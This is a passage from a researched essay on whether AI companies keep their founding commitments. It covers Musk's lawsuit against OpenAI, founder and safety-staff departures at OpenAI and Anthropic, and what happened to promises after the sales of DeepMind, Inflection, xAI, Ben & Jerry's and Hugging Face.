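Musk promised to appeal but had not filed a notice of appeal by August 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that cites the court's docket. A party normally can't appeal until the court has dealt with the whole case, and this one has a second phase about competition law. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the first phase so he could appeal sooner, but the judge had not yet entered one. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle everything that remained. xAI has an appeal against OpenAI before the Ninth Circuit,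 the federal appeals court for the region, in a separate case about trade secrets.

An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have known is largely a question of fact. Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), points out that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision, not the jury's. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be further proceedings on his claims, which no court has yet decided.

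### Why gradual change is hard to challenge

Musk had to show that he could not reasonably have discovered the alleged wrong before a certain date. International Business Times gives the dates as August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The table compares the earliest of these dates with the main events in the court's order.

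| Date | Event | What Musk could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The founders discuss a for-profit arm | He testified that he began to suspect he was "being swindled" |
| August 2018 | Altman drafts terms for the partnership | Altman sent him the draft |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the partnership | He asked Altman to make clear that he had no stake in it |
| September 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive licence to GPT-3 | He wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI |
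| **August 2021** | **Deadline for the charitable trust claim** | |
| February 2022 | Altman shares plans to end the nonprofit's formal control | The plans were private |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | The deal was public |
| August 2024 | Musk sues | |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not see the full extent of the change until 2023. The jury gave no reasons for rejecting this argument, but his own comment from September 2020 must have been hard to reconcile with it.

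His argument still points to a real problem in enforcing a founding promise. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been challenging a partnership that the nonprofit still managed and that limited investors' returns, and a court might well have found no breach. By 2023 the change was much larger, but the earlier steps had given the donor notice. Donors to an organisation that changes in small, announced steps can therefore lose their right to sue, whether or not its leaders intended this.

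Time limits on lawsuits make sense because memories fade and people make decisions assuming that old arrangements are settled. By the time of the trial, OpenAI's employees and investors had spent years building a company valued at $852 billion on a structure that Musk had known about since 2019. He also had the money and lawyers to sue earlier.

Until 1964, only California's attorney general could sue to enforce a charity's purpose in the state. That year the state's supreme court also allowed suits by people with a special interest in a charity, such as its trustees, partly because officials cannot watch every charity. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles over a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The donor had specified who could hold the professorship and required that the money go to another medical school if the university failed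 to comply.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as a donor even though he had given through intermediaries. She reasoned that barring such donors from suing would leave many charitable trusts with fewer people able to enforce them. OpenAI called this an expansion that no California court had endorsed. Because this is a trial court ruling, a higher court could disagree.

*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofits' duties. Few donors can afford such a fight, and Musk, who could, owned a competitor. The former employees could submit a brief but had made no donation to sue over. The attorneys general got binding terms from OpenAI in 2025 without a trial, but the jury did not see them. Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept the agreement with California out of evidence because neither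 side had called anyone from the attorneys general's offices to testify.

Musk had to reconstruct his terms from emails and memory, whereas the surgery donor had written down the conditions and what would happen if the university broke them. A donor to an AI developer could sign a gift agreement that requires the nonprofit to keep control and give yearly notice of any change, and that names another charity to receive the money if control ends. The parties would then have less to argue about in court, and the donor would know when the time limit for suing had started to run.

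## The personnel record: departures of founders and staff

When Musk's case came to trial in spring 2026, only two of OpenAI's 11 founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, still worked at the company, and both were defendants. Anthropic, which is five years younger, still has all seven of its co-founders, yet both companies have dropped important promises.

### OpenAI's founding team

OpenAI's 2015 announcement named Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer and seven other founding members. In 2024, the technology writer M.G. Siegler reported what had become of them, as did *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). The table continues the count to the end of 2026.

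| Founder | Left the company | Stated reason | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pamela Vagata | 2016 | None widely reported | Stripe, a payments company |
| Trevor Blackwell | 2017 | None widely reported | Not widely reported |
| Vicki Cheung | 2017 | None widely reported | Lyft, a ride-hailing company |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2017; returned in 2023 and left again in February 2024 | A job at Tesla; later, personal projects | Tesla; later his own education company |
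| Elon Musk | February 2018 | To avoid a conflict with Tesla's AI work | Tesla; founded xAI in 2023 |
| Durk Kingma | 2018 | None widely reported | Google; later Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | A project that mattered to him personally | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | To focus on AI alignment and technical work | Anthropic; later Thinking Machines |
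| Wojciech Zaremba | March 2026 | To lead the Foundation's work on AI resilience | OpenAI Foundation |
| Sam Altman | Still there | | |
| Greg Brockman | Still there | | |

Six of the nine founders who left OpenAI had gone by the end of 2018, while it was still purely a nonprofit, so outside investors and new legal structures cannot explain most of the turnover. Five of the 11 founders remained at the end of 2020 and two at the end of 2026. Both counts imply that about 14% of the remaining founders left each year.

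Zaremba is a borderline case. He now leads one of the grant programmes at the nonprofit that controls the company, according to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. He hasn't joined the nonprofit's board, so he has no vote on who runs the company.

### Five waves of departures

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after his co-founders refused to give him control. At the time, OpenAI gave only a conflict of interest with Tesla as the reason. The dispute over control became public years later.

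Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* attributes the split to disagreements with OpenAI's executives over how to build AI. Amodei has since denied that Microsoft's investment caused the split. He said in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

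In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, resigned within hours of each other. Only Leike publicly blamed a dispute over safety. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to devote much more of its effort to security, monitoring and preparing for the next generation of models. His team had not received all the computing power it was promised.

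Other safety researchers left around the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* reports his estimate that nearly half of the 30 or so staff working on long-term safety had left.

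Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced her departure in September 2024, and two research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, followed within hours. Murati said she wanted time and space for her own exploration. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) notes that all three presented their decisions as independent. In *Only one person is left from this iconic photo*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) counted only Altman as remaining from a well-known picture of OpenAI's four leaders. Brockman, who was also in the picture, was on sabbatical and returned that November.

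By 1 September 2026, 14 senior people had left OpenAI that year, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Their reasons varied. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, stepped down because of a chronic illness. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her her time at the company was ending. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, left to start something new and expressed confidence in OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

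OpenAI also lost much of its safety leadership in 2026. News Anyway's *Brad Lightcap Leaves OpenAI Ahead of $852bn IPO Push* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, both left in July. David Robinson, who worked on how OpenAI reports the safety of its models, left later in the year, a month after writing of the company, "I do not know whether we are changing fast enough" (Mint, *Who is David Robinson?*). In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomasz Korbak, later warned that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to Petryszyn's Polish report *Zwolniony z OpenAI Polak ostrzega* (2026).

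Brockman gained authority with almost every commercial departure. He took over products when Simo fell ill, and a reorganisation then gave him nearly all of the commercial side. According to Parekh's newsletter *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, Altman is still chief executive, but Brockman runs daily operations and answers only to him. Altman and Brockman, both founders, therefore had more direct control of OpenAI in late 2026 than a year earlier, when they shared it with experienced outsiders.

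### Agreements not to criticise

The reasons people gave for leaving OpenAI before May 2024 may be incomplete. That month Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back such shares, that the clause allowing this should never have been there, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

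Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. This makes his account of why he left unusually credible evidence of what he believed, though he could still have been wrong about OpenAI. Little can be inferred from the early founders' silence, because some may have had no complaint and others may have had a financial reason not to voice one.

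Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. It acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. It said former employees were free to reveal these promises and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### Anthropic's seven co-founders

Anthropic's prospectus lists seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann is often called a co-founder too, but does not belong to the entity through which the seven vote. Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021.

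If Anthropic's founders had left at the same rate as OpenAI's, the chance that all seven would still be there after nearly six years would be well under 1%, so luck is unlikely to explain why they all stayed. The seven had already worked together at OpenAI, and two of them are siblings, whereas some of OpenAI's founders barely knew one another. Anthropic's founders had also chosen one another after seeing how a disagreement over an AI company's direction could end.

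But they had not yet been able to sell shares on a public market. Each holds more than 240 million shares, worth about $18 billion at the $74 listing price assumed in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, or 1.4% of that holding, and all have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually. People with that much money can afford either to stay for the mission or to leave.

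Anthropic has lost other people who worried about its direction. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in wider society.

Two of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were still there more than ten years after the sale to Google. The third, Mustafa Suleyman, left and co-founded Inflection in 2022. Most of Inflection's staff later moved with him to Microsoft.

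### Dilution by growth

A company's early staff can become a small minority even if few of them leave. If a company has 770 employees and 12% of those remaining leave each year, about 525 are left after three years. If the company has meanwhile grown to 5,000, they make up 10.5% of the staff. They would make up only 15.4% if none of them had left, so growth reduces their share far more than departures do.

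Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 over the year. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to The Information's chart of the company. Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

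Reliable retention rates are harder to find. The best-known figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees and 67% of OpenAI's were still there two years after joining. Those rates imply yearly losses of about 11% and 18%. SignalFire tracked people's careers rather than using the companies' payrolls, and an investor can have a stake in how attractive particular start-ups appear. The table applies these rates to each company's early staff.

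| Group | Size | Share of 2026 staff if nobody had left | Share at SignalFire's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | 375 | 8% | 4% |
| OpenAI, late 2023 | 770 | 17% | 10% |
| Anthropic, start of 2023 | 85 | 2% | 1% |
| Anthropic, late 2023 | 300 | 6% | 4% |

In a check that did not depend on an investor, Sherwood News took the names of 702 employees who had signed the letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023 and asked a data company how many had since changed employers. Only 41 had left by September 2024, a rate of about 7% a year. At that rate, the staff of late 2023 would still make up about 14% of OpenAI in July 2026. But public profiles can be out of date, and the signers were probably less likely than other employees to leave after he returned.

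Anthropic has kept all its founders, but early staff make up a smaller share of its workforce than of OpenAI's. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. That means at least four in five of its employees joined in those 21 months. These newer employees may share the founders' values, since Anthropic can choose among many applicants. But few of them helped write the early promises, and most know Anthropic only as a very successful business.

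Staff may also be losing some of their power to defend a commitment. OpenAI's employees reversed the board's decision in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Rai reports that by September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. People still direct and review that work, but if AI systems eventually do most of the directing and reviewing too, a company could keep running without the employees who object.

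### Where the commitment went

These departures may weaken a company's commitment because the people who believe in it most leave first. The events of 2024 fit this explanation well. OpenAI lost about 6% of the letter's signatories in ten months, but Kokotajlo estimated that it lost nearly half of its long-term safety staff in a similar period. The comparison is rough, since many of the safety researchers who left had not signed the letter, but sampling error could hardly explain a gap that large. Hiring can partly offset such losses. OpenAI put Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, in charge of its safety teams after Heidecke left, and Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the replacements have as much influence as the people who resigned.

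The loss is less serious if the people who leave take the commitment somewhere it has more effect. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic in 2024, and Andrea Vallone, another safety leader at OpenAI, joined later. Others who left started companies that made their own promises.

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. By November 2025 it had released no product, although investors had valued it at $32 billion. But Sutskever said that month he was reconsidering the plan to go straight to superintelligence, partly because people may need to see powerful AI to understand it. His co-founder Daniel Gross, the first chief executive, had already left for Meta. The company has kept its promise while investors have been willing to fund it, but the promise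 will be harder to keep when the company needs revenue.

Murati announced Thinking Machines in February 2025 and promised that it would share its research and code. That year it published technical articles and began selling a tool for adapting other companies' open models, which fit the promise but required the company to give up little. Zoph, who had left OpenAI with Murati and helped found the company, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with two other founding members. If a commitment depends on particular people, it can return with them to the company they left.

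Anthropic has had longer to keep or break its promises, and its record is mixed. It refused the Pentagon's terms but dropped its pledge to pause. It has also changed its attitude to speed. In 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. In its 2026 filing, quoted by Rai, Anthropic tells investors that its internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, and says that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic maintains that its safety work will let it manage the risks.

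Founding a new company can also weaken the commitment at the old one. Jerry Tworek, who spent seven years as a researcher at OpenAI before starting his own company, told Krawiec in *Polak rzucił pracę w OpenAI i stworzył biznes wart 4 mld dolarów* that OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic had become extreme and had narrowed the research OpenAI could do. Anthropic cited competition when it gave up its pledge to pause. The people who left OpenAI in 2020 thus created a company with stronger safety commitments than OpenAI's, but also a rivalry that now makes such commitments harder for both companies to keep. It isn't clear whether their departure led to more restraint overall.

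Many other departures had little to do with founding promises. Noam Shazeer left Google to found Character.AI and returned in 2024 under a deal that reportedly earned him at least $750 million. Less than two years later he moved to OpenAI, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Who is the Orthodox Jewish AI genius*. He praised both employers and mentioned no dispute. Most of the executives who left in September 2024 and 2026 probably did so because of pay, rivalry, illness or the wish to run something. Mint's article on Robinson names 11 people who left, only four of whom worked on safety, ethics or the long-term effects of AI.

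Researchers' motives are harder to separate. Someone who leaves over safety may also be moving to a company whose shares are rising faster in value, and Anthropic's have risen extremely fast. Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment, but according to Entrepreneur he also said that the decision was personal and did not reflect a lack of support for safety research at OpenAI. The number of departures alone is therefore almost no help in judging whether a company is abandoning its promises. The 2020 split and the safety resignations of 2024 are the best evidence that commitments moved with people, because several colleagues with the same concerns left together and some said why.

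### When the founders stay and the promise goes

OpenAI made all of its largest changes under leaders who were there at the start. Altman and Brockman were among its leaders when it created the capped-profit partnership in 2019, when it let Microsoft's cap rise in 2023, and when it abolished the caps in 2025. Five of the 11 founders were still at OpenAI for the 2019 change. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still at the company when it dropped its pledge to pause. Even among the Stanford start-ups that had not hired an outside chief executive, about a third had changed the founder's plan.

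Most of the people who tried to hold OpenAI to its founding promises joined after its founding or never worked there. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley joined the board after 2015, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were outsiders. Sutskever was the only founder to vote for Altman's dismissal, and he reversed his position within days. Musk, another founder, sued, but he had once wanted to make OpenAI part of Tesla. A founder may find it easier than a successor to change a promise, because staff and investors are more likely to believe a founder who says the original purpose allows the change.

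A founder's own interests can also change. CzechCrunch's profile *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není* cites a Forbes estimate of Brockman's fortune at $25.5 billion. He and his wife have given $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that backs politicians favourable to AI development. Some OpenAI employees criticised this, while Brockman says he is supporting conditions in which AI can keep developing.

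OpenAI's leaders can reply that they changed their methods to serve the same goal. On this view, the nonprofit, the profit cap and open publication were all ways to make AGI benefit humanity, and keeping them after they stopped working would have put the method above the purpose. The person who chose a method may also be the best judge of when it has failed. This reply is convincing as a defense of giving up open publication, since publishing everything could help people misuse a powerful model. It is also somewhat convincing for the change to the nonprofit form, because donations could not have paid for the research.

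The argument that a promise was only a means to the mission is less convincing for the profit cap. The shares that replaced the cap would leave the nonprofit with far less if OpenAI became enormously valuable, though OpenAI may have needed the change to stay competitive. If a leader treats every specific promise as a means and only "benefit humanity" as the end, almost any decision can be defended as loyal to the mission. An adviser who wants a rule to hold in 2032 should therefore ask today's leaders which of their promises they regard as means, and what they would accept as replacements.

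## Case histories of acquired and merged AI companies

Today's leaders can tell an adviser which promises they consider essential, but they can't speak for a later buyer. Some founders have therefore tried to protect a promise before selling by writing it into the contract, creating a board to guard it, or persuading the buyer to repeat it in public. DeepMind's founders tried both a contract and a board.

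### DeepMind's conditions of sale

DeepMind's founders were in a strong bargaining position when they sold the company to Google in January 2014, because Facebook had also tried to buy it. Under the deal, Google agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. It also agreed to set up an ethics board, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that week.

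Neither side has published the contract, and accounts of the ban differ. According to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*, it covered military and surveillance uses. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, describes it in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) as covering military and weapons uses. Analysing surveillance footage for the police would break the ban in Engadget's version but perhaps not in Turner's.

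In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that an agreement from the time of the sale gave DeepMind's ethics board control of any AGI that the company built. But outsiders could not check whether the board did anything. The Guardian repeatedly asked who its members were and received one answer on the record, in January 2016, according to an article that the Oxford Martin School reproduces. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, replied that the board had convened, that it was "progressing very well" and that its discussions were confidential. A secret board can restrain a company, but its members cannot put much public pressure on it by resigning if nobody knows who they are.

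After the sale, DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get more independence. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that their ideas included a legal structure used by nonprofits. They thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were working on. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

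The founders asked for independence after they had sold their shares, when they had much less to bargain with. Google also had a reasonable case for refusing, since few owners would spend so heavily on research and then give up control of the results. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. Staff from both laboratories then built Gemini, Google's main commercial model. This made the 2014 ban harder to apply, because only DeepMind had joined Google under that condition.

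### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made a broader promise in 2018. About 4,000 employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several had resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google gave up the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms.

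The pledge seems to have influenced Google's decision later that year to withdraw its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications it needed, so the principles may not have been the whole reason.

DeepMind and its founders signed a separate public pledge in 2018 never to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. By May 2024 some DeepMind staff believed that Google was breaking its promises, and about 200 of them, or 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking DeepMind's leaders to deny military customers access to its technology. Engadget reports that Google's cloud contracts with the American and Israeli militaries allegedly included DeepMind's AI. Google replied that it followed its principles and that its Israeli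 contract was not aimed at weapons or intelligence work. If the allegation was right, the 2014 ban had already failed while the 2018 pledge was still on Google's website.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis denied compromising and said the world had become much more dangerous and democratic values could no longer be taken for granted. He also said "nothing's changed about our principles", because the basic test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

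Turner objects that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. Hassabis has a point, since the 2018 principles did include a test that weighed benefits against risks. But they applied that test to technologies that carried a risk of harm in general, and separately ruled out weapons and surveillance, whatever the benefits. Google later removed those bans and kept the test, which relied on its own judgment.

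The argument about a more dangerous world is stronger, but it does not require removing the whole list. As Turner points out, a company that wants to help democracies defend themselves could supply missile defence but refuse to supply systems that choose human targets.

### Google's contracts with the Pentagon

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all its personnel access to Gemini. Google added AI agents for unclassified work in March 2026.

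Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Its official reason was a lack of resources. The ethics review could therefore still stop a project a year after Google dropped its written ban, at least when the project was obviously a weapon.

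On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the contract says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, says that "should not" creates no obligation. Google also promised to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full control of its own. Google called the deal an extension of an existing agreement and said it remained committed to human oversight.

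An ethics review is of little help with classified work if the reviewers cannot find out what the customer is doing. The reviewers who stopped the drone project had a proposal to read, but under the April contract, Google may never learn about a particular use.

Google's deal with the Pentagon surprised DeepMind's staff. According to one researcher cited in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Employees learned of the deal from news stories, just after more than 600 of them had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse.

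Google's staff had less power to change the company's decisions in 2026 than in 2018. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven petition in 2018 were nearly 5% of a workforce of about 85,000, while the 600 people in 2026 were about 0.3% of 190,000. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first, whereas by April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for keeping its limits on military use.

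Turner had tried a different kind of pressure, guessing that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left but might listen to one person it could hardly replace. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and, in March 2026, a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for two limits on military use and a review body of seven senior staff. The body could only advise, but a yearly report to all AI employees would show when Google had overruled it.

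Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner says they did not give him an assessment before Google signed. Turner cannot know everything Dean or Hassabis said to Pichai in private, so his account does not rule out that one or both of them resisted the deal.

Turner resigned in June. Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October over the military contracts, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Liguori told the BBC that employees feared retaliation if they spoke out. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Google denies this and says it has dedicated channels for ethical concerns.

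The Maven protest did have one lasting effect. Google still had a reputation for keeping its promise more than a year after the promise ended. The New York Times reported in March 2026, in an article that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 and might do so again.

### What Hassabis's presence preserved

Hassabis led DeepMind for more than 12 years after the sale. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that he would become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai.

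Hassabis's long tenure probably helped preserve DeepMind's interest in basic science. While he was in charge, the laboratory built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him and John Jumper a share of a Nobel prize. The general mission also survived his change of role. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the aim of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity "does not change".

The ban on military use did not last even though Hassabis stayed, and he helped announce the end of Google's version of it. Google might have taken military work sooner if someone else had led DeepMind, but its clearest retreat from such work, in 2018, followed a staff petition. Hassabis had influence over matters that Google's executives were willing to leave to him, but the talks that ended in 2021 showed that they would not give up legal control.

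He could have resigned over the contracts, but that would have ended his influence over everything else. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body within the US government to oversee the leading AI laboratories, similar to the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Such oversight would at least not depend on who owns a laboratory. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* contrasts the proposal with the Pentagon contract and calls DeepMind's sale "a cautionary tale".

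Dean left Google in August to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He said it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests, which was harder to do at a public company. Google is to be one of its investors and its cloud provider, so the new company will depend to some extent on Dean's former employer from the start.

### Inflection and xAI

Inflection was a public benefit corporation from its start in 2022. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, ran it, and its main product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be a supportive companion. In March 2024 Suleyman, his Inflection co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 staff moved to Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit.

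Microsoft did not buy Inflection's shares, so no new owner had to adopt or reject its public purpose. Inflection is still a separate company, but it has a new chief executive and has turned to selling AI to businesses. It kept its status as a public benefit corporation, though most of the people who could have built something important there now worked for Microsoft, an ordinary company. The UK's competition authority treated the deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024, but its remit was to examine the effect on competition, not on Inflection's mission.

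Suleyman may have brought some of his aims to Microsoft. In November 2025 he announced a team there to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. But he is now an executive whom Microsoft can replace.

Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in March 2023. When he launched it publicly that July, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Citing state records, CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended its PBC status by 9 May 2024. xAI did not publicly announce the change at the time. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission.

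Musk merged xAI with his social network, X, on 28 March 2025, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. He said the combined company would keep to a mission of seeking truth and advancing knowledge. On 2 February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it had acquired xAI. Musk then described the shared mission as understanding the universe and extending consciousness to the stars.

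xAI's stated purpose did not change much through two mergers, while its legal duty lasted about 14 months. Musk controlled xAI throughout, so the duty mainly restrained him, and he could remove it. The purpose may have been easy to keep because a goal as broad as understanding the universe is compatible with owning a social network or a rocket company.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, offers a longer test of whether founding commitments survive a sale than any AI company can. When Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield sold the company to the consumer goods company Unilever for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement gave Ben & Jerry's an independent board to protect its social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever ran the business, but the independent directors chose their own successors and could sue Unilever.

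The arrangement lasted for more than 20 years without a public lawsuit. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, and several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever. Unilever got around the decision in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued the sales. The board sued and reached a settlement with Unilever, then sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked political statements, including a call for a ceasefire in Gaza.

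Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake. By 1 January 2026 Magnum had removed all of Ben & Jerry's independent directors, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. Magnum argues that they had become ineligible, some by exceeding term limits and others through alleged misconduct. It accuses the former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" in Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Misconduct would justify removing a director, but it would not explain why the parent company should have a say in who replaces her.

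The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that depends on the company for money, came under similar pressure. Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports that the foundation joined the suit in March 2026 after Magnum stopped funding it. Magnum said at the time that it was committed to continuing the funding.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Claims about corporate control and financial obligations can continue. Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen thinks the dispute will decide whether the brand keeps taking stands "that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy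 hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). A company spokesperson said the appointments comply with the merger agreement. The board still exists, but Magnum has removed its critics, and the court has yet to decide whether it was entitled to do so.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open AI models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", and in 2025 he turned down a $500 million investment from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Lilly's *It's Official* (2026). The offer valued the company at $7 billion, so Nvidia would have owned about 7%. Nusca (2026) reports in *It's official* that the founders refused because they wanted to stay independent, and even this stake would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder.

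On 3 September 2026, Clément Delangue and his co-founders agreed to sell all of Hugging Face to Nvidia for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. The founders are staying, and Delangue told DW that the goal was to run an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia.

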